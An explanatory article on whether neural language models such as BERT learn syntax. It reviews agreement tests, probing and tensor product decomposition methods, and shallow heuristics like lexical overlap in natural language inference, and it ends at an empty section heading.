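# Shallow heuristics behind apparent syntactic competence in neural language models

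## What it means to say that a network has learned syntax

A neural language model is a program that learns to process text from examples, without anyone writing rules of grammar into it. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights until the program does well at a task such as filling in missing words, and the program learns whatever grammar it has through that process. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used tests borrowed from linguistics to find out how much grammar these models learn, and the results are not always consistent.

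Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested BERT, a model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, on whether it favors the right form of a verb, singular or plural, when other nouns stand between the verb and its subject. BERT did so about 97 percent of the time, which seems to require identifying the subject. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, took one of the BERT models Goldberg had tested and trained it further to predict whether one sentence implies another. The resulting model predicted that "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor", and it got every test example of this type wrong.

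Perhaps BERT never encoded the difference between subject and object, and passed the verb test some other way. Or it may have encoded the difference but not used it in the second task, or used it only under certain conditions. Telling these possibilities apart requires some background on sentences, networks and how researchers test them.

### Sentences as nested phrases

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, is a string of nine words. It is also a set of phrases inside other phrases, which parentheses can show:

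((The keys (to (the cabinet))) (are (on (the table))))

The subject, "the keys to the cabinet", contains the phrase "to the cabinet", which in turn contains "the cabinet". This nesting is the sentence's hierarchical structure, which linguists usually draw as a parse tree. The verb agrees in number with "keys", the main noun of the subject. "Cabinet" is closer to the verb but does not affect its form, because it belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject. "The doctor saw the lawyer" has a simpler tree, in which "the doctor" is the subject and "the lawyer" is part of the phrase that begins with "saw". Swapping the two nouns changes who saw whom, even though the sentence still contains the same words.

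A system could get most English verbs right without any of this. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" works whenever the subject stands next to its verb, as it usually does. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95 percent of the time. The most-recent-noun rule is a shallow heuristic: it relies on surface features, such as shared words or word position, and works in common cases but fails in identifiable others. It always fails when the last noun before the verb is an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and verb and differs in number from the subject, as in the sentence about the keys. These are therefore the sentences worth testing. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network on all the words, specifically to predict verb number. It made errors in 0.83 percent of cases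 overall and in 17.6 percent of those with four attractors, where the nouns-only networks had error rates of up to 84 percent.

Goldberg's test of BERT followed the same logic. He did not train the model further, but gave it whole sentences with the verb hidden and compared the scores it assigned to the singular and plural forms. On sentences from Wikipedia, the smaller of two BERT models chose correctly in 96 to 97 percent of cases, whether there was one attractor or four, and the larger model did no better. He also tested nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the content words, so that meaning gives little help. Accuracy there fell to 83 percent for the smaller model and 80 percent for the larger. The smaller model scored only 84 percent on nonsense sentences without attractors, so attractors do not explain the drop. On hand-written sentences such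 as "the game that the guard hates is bad", the smaller model scored 89 percent, compared with 85 percent for people in an earlier study and 50 percent, which is chance, for an older type of network.

Goldberg warned against reading these comparisons too strictly. BERT receives the words after the verb as well as those before it and was trained on more text than the older networks, and Goldberg had to discard some of the test sentences. The basic result still held in other languages. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, ran a similar test in 26 languages and found that BERT chose correctly 94.3 percent of the time, though its accuracy was clearly lower in a handful of languages.

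### Vectors, pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT's design contains no parse tree. A network does arithmetic, so each word must enter it as a vector (a list of numbers). Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, illustrate this with the made-up vectors (1, 2.5, 3) for "table", (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) for "desk" and (2.1, −3, 4) for "dog". The distance is about 0.3 between "table" and "desk" and about 5.7 between "table" and "dog", which reflects how similar the words are in meaning and use. Real models use hundreds of numbers per word, with values learned during training.

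The network then transforms these vectors in layers of simple units. In the textbook case, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ to the sum, giving σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Training starts from random weights. For each example, the training algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

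Networks differ in how they combine information from the words in a sentence. A recurrent network reads from left to right and keeps one running vector for everything so far. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra machinery for controlling what stays in that vector. A transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models, instead updates each word's vector by drawing on the vectors of other words in the text, through a mechanism called attention. BERT gets its information about word order from a position vector added to each word's vector at the start. Partly for this reason, Goldberg expected BERT to do worse than recurrent networks on syntax, and he wrote that the results surprised him.

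In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe training the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no grammatical labels. The training procedure picks 15 percent of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and trains the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The model also learns to tell whether one passage really followed another. In fine-tuning, developers add a single output layer and continue training all the weights on a much smaller set of labeled examples for one task. For a task with three possible answers, the smaller BERT model gains 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights, added to roughly 110 million existing ones.

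Goldberg tested BERT after pretraining alone, using its scores for a missing word. McCoy and colleagues started from the same pretrained weights but fine-tuned them, then tested the model through a new output layer. The two results therefore come from slightly different networks and from different outputs, which matters for the puzzle about the doctor and the lawyer.

### Natural language inference and its test sets

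McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Most NLI datasets use three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained these labels to the people writing their examples with three hypotheses for a single premise, a photo caption.

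| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | Entailment: definitely true, given the premise |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral: might be true |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction: definitely false |

Entailment here means what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is looser than logical proof. "The lawyer saw the doctor" is neutral with respect to "The doctor saw the lawyer", because the doctor may or may not have seen the lawyer.

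McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI (also called MNLI). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built this collection in much the same way, using ten genres of written and spoken English, and described it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 392,702 training pairs come from only five of the genres, so developers can test a model on familiar and unfamiliar genres separately. Devlin and colleagues reported that the smaller BERT model reached 84.6 percent accuracy on the familiar genres and 83.4 percent on the unfamiliar ones.

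That small gap offers only a little reassurance, because a new genre is a mild kind of novelty. In all ten genres, paid workers wrote the hypotheses to the same three definitions, so any habit they had when writing entailed sentences probably appears in both the training and test data. A shallow heuristic that relies on such a habit will score well on both. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes in-distribution testing, which uses new examples from the same distribution as the training set, from out-of-distribution testing, which uses examples from a different one. A challenge set is an out-of-distribution test whose designers choose sentences on which a particular heuristic and the correct rule give different answers.

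Models that score almost the same on one of the two kinds of test can score very differently on the other. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the training examples. In-distribution accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, while accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66 percent. The complete failure in the earlier experiment was thus one result within a wide range, and no one could have used in-distribution accuracy to tell which copies would do poorly on the swapped sentences.

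A network may fail on out-of-distribution sentences even if it has learned the relevant syntax. Linzen and Baroni point out that artificial test sentences may differ from the training text in ways unrelated to syntax, such as how often particular words occur, and these differences may cause the errors.

### Behavior, fit and causal use

"The network has learned syntax" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

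Saying that a network has learned syntax can be a claim about its behavior, meaning that its outputs match those the correct grammatical rule would give. Goldberg's experiment provides this kind of evidence. But any finite set of test sentences is compatible with more than one rule, so each test only excludes the heuristics that its designers thought of. For example, attractors exclude the heuristic "agree with the most recent noun", but not every alternative to the correct rule.

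The claim that a network has learned syntax can also be about how well its vectors can be approximated by, or decoded into, a stated symbolic structure. The most common tool is a probe, a small model trained to read one property from another model's vectors. To look for subject number, a researcher trains the probe on a network's vectors for many sentences, to separate those with singular subjects from those with plural ones, and then tests it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the vectors, but the network may not use it. Linzen and Baroni describe a study by McCoy, Frank and Linzen of networks that turn statements into questions. Given "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the correct rule moves "do" to the front, while a simpler rule moves "don't", the first auxiliary verb. Probes could recover both auxiliaries from the networks' vectors with high accuracy,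 regardless of which one a network's behavior depended on.

Causal use, the strongest of the three claims, means that changing the encoded structure changes the output as that structure predicts. Testing it requires intervening in the network. In a study that Linzen and Baroni single out for praise, Giulianelli and coauthors used a probe to alter a recurrent network's internal state, which changed its predictions about verb agreement. Lakretz and coauthors switched off individual units in a network of the same type. They found two units that carry the subject's number, linked to others that track the structure of the sentence, and a separate group of units that follow linear distance. A network can use structure causally and still give wrong answers. This one used structure but had trouble with one agreement nested inside another, because the structural units were already occupied and only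 the distance-based ones were left.

The evidence for the three claims is still very uneven. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent recovered syntactic information, but only 19 percent of all the research surveyed intervened in the models. On a standard English benchmark, median accuracy was above 85 percent for every type of agreement and below 75 percent for several phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. Probing success did not vary as much across phenomena, which would be hard to explain if decodable information and working knowledge were the same thing. Much of the evidence still comes from BERT, a 2018 model that accounted for 30 percent of the results in the review.

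The distinction also bears on an argument from the 1980s, when critics of neural networks, most famously Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, held that thought and language depend on symbols arranged in structures, and that networks could not account for this unless they implemented such a system. Good behavior alone would not answer them, since a large enough collection of heuristics might produce it. Nor would a good fit between syntactic structure and a network's internal states, if the network does not use that structure. A network that learned hierarchical structure from plain text and was shown to compute with it would be a stronger reply. It would still not show that data alone is enough, because, as Linzen and Baroni stress, every network's design already favors some generalizations over others. Graichen and colleagues still list it as an open question whether transformers implement anything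 close to symbolic mechanisms.

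## Fit: when a model's vectors match a symbolic structure

BERT may have made its errors about the doctor and the lawyer because its vectors did not encode who saw whom. Testing this requires a specific proposal for how a list of numbers could represent the structure of a sentence, and a measure of fit, which is how closely the model's vectors match that structure.

Researchers can measure fit by building vectors out of symbols and comparing them with the model's vectors, or by trying to recover the symbols from the model's vectors.

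### Building a vector from fillers and roles

One way to describe a structure is to list which symbol occupies which position. The symbol is the filler and the position is its role, so in "doctor saw lawyer" the filler "doctor" has the role of first word. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed turning such a list into a vector called a tensor product representation (TPR). His method assigns a vector f to each filler and a vector r to each role, takes the outer product r ⊗ f of each pair, and adds up the results. An outer product is a table of the products of each number in one vector with each number in the other. If the role "second word" is (0, 1, 0) and the filler "saw" is (1, 1), the table has the rows (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

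Nobody builds this formula into an ordinary recurrent network, but training might produce something equivalent. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested this with a tool they call a tensor product decomposition network, which computes

M(flatten(Σᵢ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ))

Here "flatten" joins the rows of the summed table end to end into a single vector, and M is a matrix that converts this vector into the format of the network under study. The researcher chooses a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to each word. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, role vectors and M to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's vectors. Because every step after the outer product is linear, the formula amounts to the strong hypothesis that a given word in a given role always adds the same vector to the total, whatever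 other fillers the sequence contains.

The role scheme determines what the total can express. Suppose that "doctor" is (1, 0), "lawyer" is (0, 1) and "saw" is (1, 1), and leave out M. In a bag-of-words scheme, every word has the same role, represented by the number 1, so the encoding is the sum of the word vectors. In a left-to-right scheme, the roles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Role scheme | doctor saw lawyer | lawyer saw doctor |
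|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Left-to-right | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |

A later computation could work out who saw whom from the left-to-right vectors, which differ, but not from (2, 2). However, roles taken from the parse tree (subject, verb, object) would separate the two sentences just as well, since here the subject is always the first word and the object always the third. Positional and tree-based schemes make different predictions only when sentences vary in length or shape.

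McCoy and colleagues compared six schemes, first on sequences of digits. This is how each one labels the sequence 3, 1, 1, 6, counting positions from zero:

| Scheme | What the role records | Roles of 3, 1, 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Position from the start | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Right-to-left | Position from the end | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Bidirectional | Both positions | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) |
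| Wickelroles | The neighbors on each side (# marks an edge) | #_1, 3_1, 1_6, 1_# |
| Tree | Path from the top of a tree, left (L) or right (R) | L, RLL, RLR, RR |
| Bag-of-words | Nothing | r₀, r₀, r₀, r₀ |

The trees come from a fixed procedure that groups digits by their values, which in this case gives (3 ((1 1) 6)).

Some role schemes are special cases of others. Bidirectional roles reduce to left-to-right roles if all roles with the same position from the left share a vector, and any scheme reduces to a bag of words if all its roles share one vector. A more general scheme should therefore fit at least as well as its special cases, apart from noise in training, so the informative result is how much worse a special case fits.

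### Digit sequences and the effect of the training task

In the digit networks, an encoder turned a sequence of one to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder produced an output sequence from that vector alone. In the basic task, autoencoding, the output had to repeat the input.

McCoy and colleagues fitted a decomposition to the encoder's vectors, then replaced the encoder with the decomposition and left the decoder unchanged. Substitution accuracy is the share of inputs for which the decoder still gives the right output. It is easier to interpret than a distance between vectors because it shows whether the approximation keeps the information the decoder needs.

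They trained networks on four tasks. For the input 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3, the reversing network should give 3, 1, 5, 6, 3, 4 and the sorting network 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6. The interleaving network should take digits alternately from the left and right ends, giving 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. The table shows substitution accuracy for networks that read and write in one direction, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag-of-words |
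|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencode | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

For autoencoding, a sum of vectors, one for each digit in its position, can replace a trained recurrent encoder with almost no loss. The network relies mainly on each digit's position counted from the start of the sequence, since left-to-right roles alone reach 0.87 and right-to-left roles only 0.11. For reversal, the network relies mainly on position counted from the end, and for interleaving, which works from both ends at once, it needs both positions.

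In sorting, by contrast, the right answer does not depend on the order of the input, so the network only needs to encode how many of each digit there are. It sorted perfectly, and a bag of words approximates its vectors about as well as any other scheme does. McCoy and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn structured representations only when the task requires them. In language too, a network that can do well at its training task by encoding which words are present would be under little pressure to encode how they fit together.

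The form of the output also affects which roles fit. When the researchers paired a left-to-right encoder with a decoder that builds a tree, tree roles reached 0.88 on autoencoding and no other scheme exceeded 0.11. The encoder received the digits without a tree but learned to encode tree positions because the decoder needed them. Even on sorting, tree roles fit these networks far better (0.84) than a bag of words did (0.28), so sorting removes structure only when the decoder writes out a sequence.

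Without the matrix M, substitution accuracy on the reversal task was close to zero for every vector size the researchers tried, but it reached up to 0.99 when they included M. The network's vectors therefore match a TPR at best after a linear transformation. The researchers also reached 0.99 on reversal when they replaced the outer product with a simpler operation that multiplies the two vectors number by number, using 60-number vectors and about a fifth as many adjustable weights. The digit results are good evidence that the encoding is a sum of fillers combined with roles, but they do not show that the tensor product is what combines them.

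### Sentence encoders and the bag of words

McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to four networks that turn an English sentence into one vector. InferSent is a recurrent network trained on SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' dataset for inference from photo captions. Skip-thought learned to predict neighboring sentences. The other two, SST and SPINN, combine word vectors by following a parse tree. SST learned to rate movie reviews, and SPINN was also trained on SNLI.

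The researchers had no decoder to reuse, so they trained a simple classifier on each encoder's original vectors, froze it, and replaced those vectors with the approximations. They counted how often the classifier's prediction stayed the same. On sentiment, paraphrase and sentence similarity, the role scheme hardly affected this agreement. For SPINN, average agreement on these three tasks was 0.74 with a bag of words and between 0.73 and 0.76 with the structured schemes.

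Structure helped only on the inference task. The table gives the rate of agreement with the original predictions, followed by accuracy on the task.

| Encoder | Agreement, tree roles | Agreement, bag-of-words | Accuracy, tree roles | Accuracy, bag-of-words | Accuracy, original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Skip-thought | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
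| SST | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| SPINN | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

SPINN is the clearest exception to the bag-of-words pattern. SST has an equally large gap in agreement, but its original vectors give only 0.42 accuracy on a three-label task, so there is little correct inference for the roles to preserve. Even for SPINN, most of the gain comes from including any information about order. Left-to-right roles reach 0.72 agreement, and tree roles add only 0.04, although SPINN's design follows a parse tree.

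A more controlled test revealed more structure. If an encoding is a sum of words in left-to-right roles, then subtracting the vector for "I see" from the vector for "I see now" leaves only "now" in third position. Subtracting "you know" from "you know now" should leave the same thing. With right-to-left roles, the two differences would not match, because adding "now" changes the role of every earlier word. McCoy and colleagues built sets of such analogies, each of which should hold under some role schemes and fail under others. All four encoders did worst on the set for bag-of-words roles and best, or nearly best, on the set for bidirectional roles. They interpret this to mean that the vectors weakly encode structure, but that information about word identity mostly obscures it.

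The sorting result offers an explanation. Earlier researchers had achieved high accuracy on SNLI with a model that ignores word order, so networks that learned from SNLI may have had little need to encode word order. This conjecture is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly, since nobody retrained the sentence encoders on a task that demands more structure. It also applies less directly to BERT, which learned mostly during pretraining, before any inference task.

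### Recovering a parse tree from word vectors

BERT produces a vector for every word, which allows a more direct search for hierarchical structure. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looks in these vectors for dependency trees, a kind of parse tree in which links connect words directly. Hewitt's post explaining the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link from "was", because the chef was out of food, while "store" is four links away, even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

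The number of links between every pair of words is enough to reconstruct the tree, apart from the direction of the links. Hewitt and Manning therefore asked whether distances between BERT's vectors match distances in the tree. They did not expect this of the whole vector, which has to hold a lot besides syntax, so their probe first multiplies each vector h by a matrix B. The squared distance between words i and j is then

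d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B to minimize the total loss over a set of sentences with hand-annotated trees. The loss for each sentence is the sum of the absolute differences between tree distance and squared vector distance over all pairs of words, divided by the square of the sentence's length.

Squared distances between vectors can exactly match the distances between words in a tree. If "was" is at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "ran" at (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 from "was" to "chef", 1 from "chef" to "ran", and 1 + 1 = 2 from "was" to "ran", which equals the number of links between each pair in the tree. Ordinary distance would give about 1.4 for the last pair. The same construction works for a tree of any size if each link has its own dimension.

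To turn predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. On newspaper text, the probe placed 82.5 percent of links correctly from the best layer of the larger BERT model and 77.0 percent from ELMo, a recurrent model. Linking each word to the next scores 48.9 percent. A second probe, which matches the length of a transformed vector to a word's depth in the tree, identified the top word of the sentence about 90 percent of the time. Allowing B to produce more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, so the relevant information took up a small part of the space, which has 1,024 dimensions in the larger BERT model.

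### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe trained on annotated trees could pick up some syntax from the annotations. To control for this, Hewitt and Manning ran the same probe on vectors from a recurrent layer with random weights, placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. The probe scored 59.8 percent, mostly by making small changes to the simple chain. Training on text therefore accounts for a large part of BERT's score, but a probe can get this far with word identities and some mixing of neighboring words.

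Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue more generally that if the vectors preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a part-of-speech probe can score well by memorizing that "walk" is a verb (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), without using any information about the word's function in its sentence.

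To measure this, they built control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can only succeed by memorizing the labels one by one. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For predicting dependency links, the control assigns each word one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. These are their results on the first layer of ELMo, with standard settings:

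| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, probe with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear probe | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, probe with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can also learn nearly any arbitrary labeling. On dependency links, the more powerful probe was slightly more accurate on meaningless attachments than on real ones. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

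Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), which earlier researchers took as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

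Hewitt and Liang did not run their control tasks on the structural probe, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to it. The structural probe is restricted to a single matrix and a fixed distance formula. But the most similar probe they tested, the bilinear probe, also applies one matrix to pairs of vectors and still had considerable capacity to memorize.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one label, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so the score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning about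 memorization, but it does not cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's. It is still in standard use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probe accuracy.

### Nearby words and deep trees

Besides memorizing words, a probe can get a good average score by favoring neighboring words, because most dependency links in English text connect words that are close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for this bias in structural probes on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two language models from 2023, and on the larger version of BERT. They also tested the Polar Probe, an extended version that predicts the direction and grammatical type of each link.

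In ordinary web text, accuracy fell with the distance between linked words and with their depth in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probe did no better than distances between the raw vectors. Word predictability made little difference, which suggests that the probes were not just picking up familiar word combinations. That finding is somewhat at odds with earlier work by Maudslay and Cotterell, which Diego-Simón and colleagues cite as evidence that probes generalize poorly to sentences made of nonsense words.

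Distance and depth often go together in natural text, so the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences in which they controlled each factor. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates subject and verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb are the deepest in the tree but are adjacent. The probes did better on these innermost pairs than on the outer ones, so distance affected accuracy more than depth did.

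A single phrase between subject and verb could mislead the probes. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. They made more errors when the two nouns agreed in number, and still more when the verb had the wrong form. The errors were somewhat less severe with BERT, which has access to the words on both sides. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had shown BERT's subjects and verbs staying close together in four sentences with intervening nouns, but the larger test is a reason not to rely on a few examples.

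These results do not show that the models lack the structure. BERT did well on Goldberg's verb test even with several attractors, so it must have tracked the subject's number somehow. Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible sources of error: the probes learned mostly from links between adjacent words, the models may encode syntax in a way that a linear transformation distorts, and the models may encode some sentences badly. Their experiments do not separate these causes. The probes still recovered syntactic links much more accurately than raw vector distances or a baseline using word positions. Structural probes therefore detect some syntactic structure, but their average scores overstate how well they recover the tree in sentences where it differs from word order.

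### Reconstructing vectors from linguistic features

A decoding score also doesn't measure how much of the vector the decoded property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction with an encoding probe, which uses linear regression to predict the model's vectors from linguistic features. Like tensor product decomposition, the encoding probe builds vectors from a symbolic description, but it uses a list of separate features instead of fillers and roles.

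The measure is unexplained variance, 1 − R², the share of variation in the vectors that the regression does not predict. Shen and colleagues first fit the regression with all features, then remove one group and fit it again. The rise in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond the others. This matters for syntax because word identity and grammatical category overlap heavily. If a probe can decode categories only because certain words are usually nouns, removing the category labels should not increase unexplained variance as long as word identity remains in the regression.

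For the smaller BERT model, removing the syntactic features made the reconstruction worse, even with word information still available. Removing the word information had a larger effect. This counts against the view that syntax can be decoded from BERT only as a by-product of word identity, and it agrees with the earlier account of sentence vectors, in which words dominate and structure adds something.

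This result is weaker evidence for hierarchical structure in particular, because the features that Shen and colleagues group as syntax include word position and sentence length as well as parts of speech, dependency types and depth in the tree. Some of the group's contribution may therefore come from linear order. Shen and colleagues also warn that a group's measured contribution depends on how many features it has and how rich they are, so the ranking of words above syntax is tentative.

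Their experiments on speech models give the clearest example of how a property can be easy to decode from a vector and still make up a negligible part of it. After fine-tuning a model to identify speakers, they could still decode speech sounds from its top layers with reasonable accuracy. But information about those sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the same layers, which had come to represent speaker identity almost exclusively.

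### What fit leaves open

A poor fit may only mean that the researcher tried the wrong structure. A digit network with a bidirectional encoder and decoder repeated its input correctly 83 percent of the time, but no role scheme gave a substitution accuracy above 0.18. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether it used a scheme they had not considered, an encoding other than a TPR, or no consistent method. Later researchers, working with a set of artificial commands called SCAN, partly removed the need to guess by training a network to find the roles. Choosing the right description is still difficult. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) discusses a transformer trained on multiplication, in which the representations of digits look like simple directions but on closer inspection form a pentagonal prism.

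A good fit holds only for the kind of input on which it was measured. McCoy and colleagues fitted their sentence decompositions to photo captions after finding that Wikipedia text gave worse results. The subject of a short, simple sentence is usually the first noun, so a scheme based on position and one based on the tree may fit such sentences almost equally well. The two schemes would assign different roles in "The lawyer near the doctor left", where the noun next to the verb is not its subject, but this difference would barely affect the measured fit if the sample contained few such sentences.

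Neither kind of fit shows that the rest of the network uses the structure. The structural probe reads vectors from BERT but feeds nothing back into it. Substitution accuracy is stronger evidence, because the network's own decoder has to work with the approximation. But the test replaces the whole encoding and checks only that the output stays correct. A test of causal use would change specific fillers or roles, for example by swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" inside the vector, and check whether the output changes to match.

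## Shallow heuristics: the lexical overlap rule and its relatives

BERT's vectors reflect much of the parse tree, but the fine-tuned model still misclassified every pair like the one about the doctor and the lawyer. McCoy and colleagues attribute such errors to a shallow heuristic of predicting entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, in any order.

Wrong answers alone do not show that a model relies on a shallow heuristic. It could also make mistakes because it has not learned the relevant syntax, because of noise, or because it follows a sound rule that has exceptions. These causes produce different patterns of error.

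### How a heuristic differs from other sources of error

Suppose a test has 1,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and 1,000 in which it does not, and that in every pair the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. A model with no information about how the sentences relate would have to guess, and would get about half of each set right. A model that applied the correct rule but made occasional random errors would get some pairs wrong in both sets. A model that followed the overlap rule would judge that the hypothesis follows in all 2,000 pairs, so all its errors would be in the second set.

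Accuracy far below chance is more informative than accuracy near chance, because guessing would almost never produce 1,000 wrong answers out of 1,000. A model that answered "entailment" to every question would produce the same pattern on this test, but it would be right on only about a third of ordinary MultiNLI examples. Diagnosing the heuristic therefore requires good accuracy on an ordinary test as well as systematic failure where the heuristic and the correct rule give different answers.

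The overlap rule is different from a sound rule with exceptions. English speakers form most past tenses by adding "-ed", and a child who says "goed" has the right rule but hasn't memorized one of its exceptions. No better general rule would have produced "went". In the doctor and lawyer example, a better general rule would be to check who is the subject and who is the object. Memorizing exceptions would not fix the overlap rule, because swapping the subject and object of almost any sentence that has both creates a new counterexample.

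### Three rules, each narrower than the one before

McCoy and colleagues describe three heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic is the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made of the premise's words. The subsequence heuristic is the rule that a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words. The constituent heuristic is the rule that a premise entails any complete subtree of its parse tree, such as a whole clause. Each rule works for some sentences and fails for others:

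| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. | The banker saw the actor. | Yes |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | Yes |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No |
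| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | Yes |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | No |

A complete subtree always covers an unbroken run of words, so the subsequence heuristic accepts every hypothesis that the constituent heuristic accepts. An unbroken run of the premise's words contains only the premise's words, so the overlap heuristic accepts it too. The reverse does not hold, as the tree for the dancing senator shows:

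((The senator (near (the lawyer))) danced)

"The lawyer danced" appears as three consecutive words in its premise, but no pair of parentheses encloses exactly those words. A model that followed only the constituent heuristic would reject it, while a model that followed either of the two broader heuristics would accept it. "The lawyer visited the doctors" does not appear as consecutive words in its premise, so only a model that followed the overlap heuristic would accept it.

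"Shallow" fits the constituent heuristic less well than the other two. A model needs the parse tree to apply this heuristic, and goes wrong only by ignoring how a word like "if" affects the clause that follows. Such an error is therefore not evidence that the model lacks hierarchical structure. The overlap heuristic requires no structure, so errors that only the overlap heuristic explains are the most relevant to whether a model uses syntax.

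### Why training rewards the rules

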